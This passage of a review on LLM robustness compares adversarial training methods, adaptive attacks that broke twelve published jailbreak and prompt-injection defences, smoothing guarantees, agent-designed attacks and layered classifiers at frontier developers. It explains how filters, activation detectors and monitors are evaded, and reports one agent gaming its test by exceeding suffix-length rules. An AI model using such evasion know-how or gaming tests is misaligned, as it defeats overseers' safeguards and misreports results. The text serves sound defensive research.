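The paper reports attacks on each trained model using seven methods and 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, in per cent. R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes. ALO-ASR covers all seven methods, including three not shown in the table.

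| Training | Persuasion prompts | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT, released model | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Persuasion prompts only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with 10% GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

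R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but only about a third of the persuasion prompts. Training only on persuasion prompts stopped nearly all of those prompts but fewer than half of the GCG attacks. An attacker who could try all the attacks succeeded equally often against both defences.

MixAT did well even on attacks missing from its training, and how it combines rewordings with shifts seems to matter. A variant called DualAT alternates between reworded requests without shifts and plain requests with them. Its ALO-ASR was 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. When only a fifth of the batches used rewordings, the rates on Zephyr were 72.5% for DualAT and 20% for MixAT.

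Generating all the training attacks once, on the base model, raised ALO-ASR from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B.

### How solid are these numbers?

MixAT's 15% is six successes out of 40 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 30%. That range is still well below the 70% for CAT, but three runs of the attacks on the same CAT model gave ALO-ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. This variation may explain why Xhonneux and colleagues found PAIR more successful on R2D2 than on CAT (40% against 10%), while *MIXAT* found the reverse.

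A larger test supports the ranking. It used 240 requests and left out the GCG and human-written jailbreak attacks, and ALO-ASR was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The researchers also tried 40 harmful requests from a different collection, XSTest, and PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 87.5% of them, compared with 7.5% on HarmBench. R2D2's apparent resistance to PAIR evidently depended on the wording of HarmBench's requests. None of the four attack methods tried on XSTest succeeded against MixAT.

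Two figures are slightly lower in the paper's text than in its tables. MixAT's ALO-ASR on Zephyr is 12.5% instead of 15%, and the result for pre-generated attacks on Llama-3-8B is 52.5% instead of 55%. The figures in the text probably exclude the human-written jailbreaks, since a table of repeated runs without them also gives 12.5%. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

The choice of base model makes a bigger difference. The next table gives ALO-ASR and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered, both in per cent. The *MIXAT* researchers trained the models in the CAT column themselves.

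| Base model | ALO-ASR: none added, CAT, MixAT | Harmless requests answered: none added, CAT, MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100, 67.5, 15 | 98.8, 50.0, 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100, 95, 52.5 | 99.2, 68.8, 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90, 82.5, 25 | 98.0, 48.4, 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100, 82.5, 12.5 | 94.4, 73.2, 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100, 92.5, 15 | 99.2, 52.4, 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100, 82.5, 7.5 | 98.8, 42.0, 47.2 |

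According to the abstract, MixAT's ALO-ASR (the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds) is under 20%, but it was 25% on Llama-3-8B and 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests. None of the six models tested was a frontier model, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. MixAT did best on the largest, but six models from four families are too few to show that it works better on larger models.

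Most of the results also come from models compressed to four bits per weight. With no compression in training or testing, ALO-ASR on Zephyr rose to 22.5% for MixAT and 90% for CAT. Repeated tries also help the attacker. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B, a higher temperature made at least one harmful answer more likely, though the average success rate stayed about the same.

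Latent training proved hard to reproduce. The released Llama-3-8B model from Sheshadri and colleagues had an ALO-ASR of 40%, but a copy that the *MIXAT* researchers trained with the public code had 67.5%. On Zephyr, one version of latent training left ALO-ASR at 97.5%. Another lowered it to 52.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, no better than guessing.

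### The price in refused harmless requests

XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that may look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Qwen2.5-32B answered 98.8% of them before MixAT training and 47.2% afterwards. Some of the added robustness may be general caution, because a model that refuses half of all risky-looking questions will also refuse many jailbreaks.

This loss barely shows up on ordinary benchmarks. The same model's MMLU score fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that researchers usually run such tests without the formatting that marks a chat, and a model may refuse far more with that formatting than without it. The model's score on MT-Bench, which uses chat formatting and grades written answers, fell from 85.4% to 70.3%.

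Even tests of over-refusal can give conflicting results. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. *MIXAT* reports that the released model answered all 40 questions in a simple harmless set but only 63.6% of those in XSTest.

Over-refusal may be avoidable. When every MixAT batch on Zephyr started from a reworded request, the model answered 93.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, and ALO-ASR was 12.5%, no worse than with the default mix. Persuasion-only training, which also leaves out plain harmful requests, gave 94.0% on XSTest. Perhaps training on plain requests with shifted embeddings teaches a model to refuse short, blunt questions. However, 7.5% of plain harmful requests then succeeded, compared with none under the default. This was a single run, and three runs of the default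 gave XSTest scores between 62.8% and 88.4%, so the finding needs repeating.

A developer can also adjust the balance after training. MixAT stores what it has learned as a separate addition to the original weights W₀, so the final weights are

W = W₀ + λAB

where A and B are small matrices and λ is normally 1. On Zephyr, values of λ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness at little cost in usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse far more.

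### Back to text for prompt injection

Continuous training has done less well against prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) inserted ten trainable embeddings into the injected text of each training example, optimised them to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey the injection, then trained the model to ignore it. It tested six configurations, using three places to insert the embeddings and either five or ten optimisation steps. In testing, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text templates. Usefulness, measured by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was as low as 25.9%, compared with 46.7% for template training.

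This is weaker evidence against continuous training than it looks. The test used fixed templates, which favours a model trained on fixed templates. When attackers could adapt their injections, 85% to 95% of the injections succeeded against that model, and the comparison has no results for the continuous versions under those attacks. Inserting new embeddings is also a different attack from slightly shifting existing ones.

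Chen and colleagues then trained on text instead. For each example, a PAIR-style search made 240 attempts against the current model, and the model trained on the best one. They also changed the training loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps a model close to a reference, here the undefended model, and on an injected prompt that reference tends to obey the injection. The SecPO loss shows the reference the clean prompt instead:

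−log σ( β log [P(good | injected) / P₀(good | clean)] − β log [P(bad | injected) / P₀(bad | clean)] )

P is the model being trained, P₀ is the reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how much weight the reference model gets. Xhonneux and colleagues had done much the same in CAPO, a preference-based version of CAT. They gave the reference model the unshifted request because training was otherwise unstable.

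The table shows how often three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded, in per cent. The first two allowed 800 attempts per case and the third allowed ten.

| Model and attack | Templates, DPO | Searched text, DPO | Searched text, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker model | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
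| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker model | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Average scores on six tests of usefulness did not fall on either model. Usefulness is harder to preserve when training against jailbreaks, because the model has to learn to refuse them and can easily learn to refuse too much. Training against injected prompts doesn't involve practising refusals, since the right response is a helpful answer to the user's real question. Chen and colleagues did not test their method on jailbreaks.

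The Qwen model needed no search of its own because it trained on injections saved from the Llama run. That seems to conflict with MixAT's poor results from pre-generated attacks. One likely reason is that MixAT's attacks were generated on an untrained base model, whereas the saved injections came from searches against a model that was becoming more robust. Reuse may still weaken the defence. With DPO, genetic search succeeded in 60.9% of cases against Qwen but only 29.2% against Llama, although the two models also differ in other ways.

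## How do published defences fare when the attacker adapts to them?

In the prompt-injection experiments just described, a model trained on fixed templates resisted injections built from those templates but followed most adaptive ones. Researchers had already seen many similar gaps with image classifiers.

### The lesson from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and can't guide an attack, although images that fool the classifier still exist. The attacker can get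 past this by running the classifier with the rounding but computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. If a defence alters its input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

With adjustments like these, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training held up better. A classifier trained against freshly computed attacks still labelled 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack. The paper also lists signs that a test is too weak. For example, an attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, so if it sometimes fails, it is searching badly.

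Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. They picked 13 recent defences and broke every one with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. An adaptive test by a defence's inventors is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone else has tried to break the defence.

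The problem persists. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) describes an image defence accepted at a leading security conference that year. Changing one line of its evaluation code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The defence's inventors proposed an extra component to prevent this, but another one-line change broke that too.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, did the same for language models. They argued that tests of language-model defences were worse than tests of image defences had been a decade earlier, because most used static prompts or generic attacks with little compute. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

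They chose 12 published defences and attacked each with whichever of four methods seemed most likely to work:

- **Gradient search.** This was ordinary GCG, which they used on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model writes a prompt, sees the answer and a score, and tries again, five times per session and in 32 sessions per case. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights towards prompts that scored well. The attacker also gets the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
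- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, which rewarded short successful attacks.

The table shows the best result of the automated attacks. The figures for the filters and the two anti-injection prompts are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

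| Type of defence | Defence | Aimed at | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98 |
| Protective prompt | Spotlighting | Injection | 99 |
| Protective prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 95 |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100 |
| Extra training | StruQ | Injection | 100 |
| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 96 |
| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 90 |
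| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 94 |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 90 |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 71 |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | over 80 |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 95 |

Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and compares the actions from the two runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

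Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are jailbreak defences. The other ten, including all four filters, were tested against prompt injections, mostly in AgentDojo. In that test, an AI agent handles emails, calendars and files that contain planted instructions. The paper therefore provides broader evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks.

### A protective prompt and Circuit Breakers

RPO uses a gradient search, much as GCG does, to find text that makes the model refuse, and the developer adds this text to every conversation. On HarmBench, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the protective text and without it. The developer had optimised the text against a particular set of attacks, and its protection evidently did not extend far beyond them.

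Circuit Breakers is a more ambitious defence. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attacks vary endlessly but all have to make the model write something harmful. They therefore left the prompts alone and changed how the model represents harmful answers. If r₀ is the original model's internal representation of a text and r is the trained model's, training minimises

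c₁ × max(0, cos(r₀(h), r(h))) + c₂ × ‖r₀(b) − r(b)‖

where h is a harmful text and b a harmless one. The first term reaches zero when the new representation of the harmful text is at right angles to the old one, which should leave the model unable to continue coherently. The second keeps harmless text as it was. Early in training nearly all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two weigh the same.

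Averaged over ten test conditions, the method cut the attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. Llama's score for written answers barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic".

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted a result from the original tests. A continuous attack with no limit on its size had worked on only 9.6% of requests to Llama and 15.7% to Mistral, although the rule from image research is that such an attack should always succeed. They raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2% by using a different optimiser and a more sensible starting point, then to 100% for both models by sampling up to 20 answers during each attack. Sampling gives the attacker more chances, so 51.7% and 57.2% are the fairer figures to compare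 with the original ones.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without Circuit Breakers. Schwinn and Geisler note that it is unrealistic against closed models, because the attacker needs the weights. The attack showed that the original test was weak, but not that a user could break the defence with text prompts alone.

Nasr and colleagues supplied that evidence a year later, when their reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench with ordinary text. The attacker still had more access than a chatbot user, because the attack's score used the model's probabilities. Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, and they argue that these defences fail because such training doesn't generalise. That explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than Circuit Breakers, which trains on harmful answers rather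 than attack prompts. Its weak point is more likely the assumption that harmful answers have similar representations inside the model however the attacker obtains them.

### Filters and detectors

Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The search attack had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a commercial service does not have to reveal. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

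Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combining weak detectors also failed for images, since the combinations were not much harder to fool than the detectors alone. An attacker can add the detectors' scores to the quantity they are optimising and search for one input that gets past all of them.

The same approach works against detectors that read a model's internal activations. HiddenDetect flags a prompt when activations in certain layers resemble those of a refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested it against a version of GCG that also minimised this resemblance. The detector caught almost none of the attacks. Attempts both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama-2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna.

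Attacks can still evade a detector that monitors more of the activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, whose attacks made activations look normal to detectors that measured thousands of dimensions at once. These attacks need the model's gradients, so they matter most for open-weight models.

### Why people did better than programs

People have so far been better than automated attacks at breaking language models, whereas in image research a short program beats any human attacker. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios, each a combination of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

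As a group, the contestants did much better than the search, but that comparison favours them because hundreds of people count as one attacker, while the search was run only once. Three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. All the scenarios involved prompt injection, so the contest did not measure how people compare with programs at jailbreaking.

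Gradient attacks performed worst, and Nasr and colleagues generally advise against them. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping whole tokens, and GCG makes no use of a sentence's meaning. The two methods based on language models imitate how a person can guess what caused a refusal and try a different approach.

Automated attackers also exploit flaws in the scoring. One attacker got a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

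### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A mathematical guarantee could end this cycle, since it would cover attacks that nobody has tried. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, came closest to offering one for jailbreaks. They noticed that randomly changing a tenth of the characters ruins most GCG suffixes. Their defence makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and collects the model's answers. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns one from the larger group.

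If a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives 99.4% and an α of 0.6 gives 83%. Voting cannot rescue a weak defence, though. If α is 0.4, the success rate is only 37%.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. In a 168-character prompt with a 95-character suffix, changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, of which about nine fall in the suffix on average. If k is 5, almost every copy is harmless and the defence is nearly certain to work. But if k is 17, no copy has enough changes, because only 16 characters change, so α is zero and the defence is not guaranteed to work at all.

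The guarantee covers brittle suffixes, so an attacker can look for a prompt that isn't brittle. Readable prompts are an obvious candidate because models, like people, can read text with a few typing errors. In the original tests, using seven or more copies cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved, even though PAIR had not adapted to the defence.

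Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defence, SmoothLLM, adaptively, using an approximation of it with usable gradients, and this attack did no better than ordinary GCG. Given what happened with images, that result may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. Nasr and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM.

Even for GCG the assumption is too tidy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success fades gradually as more characters change. On Llama-2 it followed roughly

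0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which falls below 5% at six characters but never below 1.3%. They replace the original assumption with a weaker one, that changing k or more characters leaves the attack at most a chance ε of working. A developer chooses an acceptable ε, measures the k that achieves it and calculates how many copies to run. This is more honest, but it turns the guarantee into a forecast based on known attacks. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the random copies.

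Some defences have guarantees that hold for every attack within narrow limits. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), a classifier judges many copies of a prompt, each containing a random selection of its meaningful tokens. If an attacker edits only a few tokens, many copies contain none of the edits. With 20 meaningful tokens and two edits, 55% of copies contain no edits when each keeps five tokens, but only 24% when each keeps ten. Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but makes the prompt harder to understand. The guarantee covers only a set number of token edits, so it does not apply if an attacker rewrites the whole request.

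SmoothLLM also requires extra computation and can reduce accuracy. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still bears most of the burden, since GCG needs 256,000 queries and the defence at most about 20. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with 20 copies it is a factor of 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out that an attacker can reuse a universal suffix, while the developer has to run the extra copies for every prompt from every user.

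### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. *Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and since updated, tests how far AI agents can automate attack design. The agents received 33 published token-level attack methods and their results, then repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

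The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. The test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The agents' best method got 80% of them past the model, compared with 48% for the best older method. A second, independent run of the agents produced a method that got 75% past. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, about as much as one standard GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

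These figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because each is the highest score among 100 versions on the same 40 requests. After getting past the safeguard, the attacker also still has to get a harmful answer from the model behind it.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, the largest version of the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. The agents developed their methods on three unrelated models with about 7 billion parameters, using a task that did not involve injection. Their best methods still succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best older method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The attacker only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

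This work required access to the target's weights, so it does not transfer directly to closed models. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published ideas, and when one agent stopped finding improvements, it began to game the test, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The agents automated the search for better optimisers more than the analysis that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. *Claudini* cites a test of that analysis, a harder skill, in which the best agents succeeded against real image defences only 21% of the time.

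Even so, a developer can now run a much stronger attack than GCG without hiring an attack specialist. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand such agent-designed attacks. That seems reasonable for open models, as long as nobody treats passing as proof of robustness.

### Must a defence withstand unlimited effort?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample compute, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. The best argument for this standard is that researchers can measure only the compute used by attacks somebody has tried. The compute an attacker actually needs may be far lower, and it falls as methods improve. In *Claudini*, the compute per attack stayed the same while the success rate rose from 48% to 80%. In principle, Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rest on computational difficulty, as encryption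 does, but not those that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

The opposing view is that a defence can be useful even if it would eventually fail, just as manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. Ehghaghi and colleagues' risk-compute curves apply this idea to jailbreaks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra build it into their choice of ε. A standard that all 12 defences fail also doesn't help a developer choose between them. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, add that evaluations often ignore the burden defences place on legitimate users. Nasr and colleagues themselves concede that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

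Attackers with a limited number of attempts often fail. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, gave attacker models up to 15 attempts to manipulate agents built on frontier models. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded within 15. A static test would have missed nearly all of these successes, but the agents still withstood more than four-fifths of the attacks.

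Nasr and colleagues' data let us apply the cost standard to the defences they broke. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, the search attack's success rate and the median number of queries before its first success. The median excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded, so it understates the attacker's effort.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Attack success | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done | Attack success | Queries |
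|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 72% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 76% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 14 | 75% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 77% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 61% | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 42% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 54% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 66% | 71% | 110 |

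On Gemini, no defence raised the median above 46 queries, which a program can send in minutes. PIGuard, the filter that reached 46, also cut the number of completed tasks almost by half. These defences therefore do badly by either standard. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini raised the attacker's effort more than most of the defences did. But the paper's claim that protective prompts add no robustness is too strong, because Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%.

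The contest results are more favourable to MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it cut the success rate of contestants' submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need nearly 30 times as many tries. But on GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

How much work a defence takes to break is the more useful standard for a developer who has to choose one, but only if that work is measured with attackers who know the defence and try hard to break it. It also matters whether attackers can reuse what they find. A jailbreak that takes a month to develop and then fails on the next request may be too much work for most attackers. If it works on every request and its inventor posts it online, other attackers can use it without repeating that work.

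## What protects deployed frontier models, and where has it failed?

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences one at a time, but an attacker on a current commercial model faces several at once. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs. It also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse and may restrict the riskiest capabilities to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this combination defence in depth, a term Anthropic also uses.

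Suppose one attack in ten gets past the model's refusals and one in twenty gets past the classifiers. If the layers fail independently, only one attack in 200 gets past both. But real layers can share weaknesses, and an attacker who can work on each layer separately may need only the effort of beating one plus the effort of beating the other. Developers therefore have to test the whole system as well as its parts.

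### Refusal training and reasoning about policy

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A persistent attacker could have good odds even against a model that refuses 91.5% of attempts. If a model refuses each attempt independently with probability q, it refuses all n attempts with probability qⁿ. For ten attempts, that is 41% when q is 0.915 and 0.5% when q is 0.59. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and some requests are harder to get answered than others.

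OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attacker models talk to Astra over several turns and adjust to its answers. When the attackers get n attempts, Astra passes only if none of them obtains unsafe help. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models. The attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, so the training seems to generalise to some extent.

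Another test uses fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. The comparison with older models is less informative in this test because the attackers had written the prompts to beat those models. Neither test includes the classifiers that protect the public version.

OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement. For prompt injection, it describes adversarial training against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. At least one frontier developer has evidently found it practical to train against attacks written as actual text.

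Astra also reasons before it answers. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train such models to write a long chain of thought, in which they can check a request against the company's policies. This might help with the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, because a model that has never seen a harmful request in some unusual form may still work out what the request means and apply a rule it already knows.

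In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation before answering, and gave them no adversarial training for the tasks. Against many of the attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as computation increased.

Extra reasoning helped less when the policy left room for argument about whether a request was harmful. The researchers also found attacks aimed at the reasoning, including some that made the model reason less. Longer reasoning has not replaced adversarial training, and OpenAI credits robustness training for Astra's jailbreak results.

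### Classifiers trained on a written constitution

Jailbreaks that get past the main model's refusals are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers around it, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are among the best documented, were designed mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

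The constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Anthropic then varies the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart.

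Because the training data is synthetic, Anthropic can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. It doesn't have to collect enough real attacks first. The classifiers can still miss a form of attack that neither the rules nor the variations cover.

The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so it blocked about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

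In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to try to break the system. Participants were given eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all of them. They spent about 3,700 hours on the test and found one universal jailbreak.

That is a good result for a defence facing motivated people, especially compared with the research defences that failed against every strong attack. But 3,700 hours is the total across many participants of varying skill, so it doesn't mean that a skilled attacker would need that long.

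The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Further testing showed that the first version was vulnerable to attacks in which the input and the output each looked harmless on its own. These attacks often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of expert-level science, some jailbreaks lowered the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%, where guessing would score 25%. Other jailbreaks lowered the score much less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find more of those.

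Anthropic responded with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the output together with the input. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute by 50%.

To save computation, Anthropic put a cheaper check in front. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the stronger classifier costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the stronger one, the average cost is

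c₁ + f × c₂

If the stronger classifier takes half as much computation as the model itself and only 1% of exchanges reach it, it adds just 0.5% to the computation on average. Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable, because a false alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. But the first check must not miss many attacks, because only flagged exchanges reach the stronger classifier.

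In the final design, the first check is a linear probe on the model's internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, which combines the probe with the stronger classifier. The model has already computed h in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Anthropic also found that the probe and the external classifier catch different attacks, which is why the second stage uses both.

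| | First version (2025) | Two-stage version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Input and output separately | Whole exchange and internal activations |
| Added compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 points higher | 0.05% |
| Human testing | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | None in about 1,700 hours |

The new version's compute estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while its refusal rate comes from a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

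The last row is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If testers still found universal jailbreaks at the old rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any kind is better evidence. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate for any defence Anthropic has evaluated.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal activations. The attacks on HiddenDetect did manipulate them, but they used gradients, which users of a closed model cannot compute. The argument is therefore reasonable for Claude as long as its weights stay secret, but it would not hold for the same probe on an open-weight model.

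### Watching accounts as well as exchanges

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed systems: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (about $330 and 660,000 queries) and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 (about $210 and 800,000 queries).

Queries cost a twentieth of a cent or less, so the price would deter hardly anyone, but the number of queries is hard to hide. A classifier that checks each exchange separately treats the 600,000th attempt like the first, even if the same account has already triggered it thousands of times. Monitoring all of an account's traffic can reveal the pattern, and the account can be closed long before the search succeeds.

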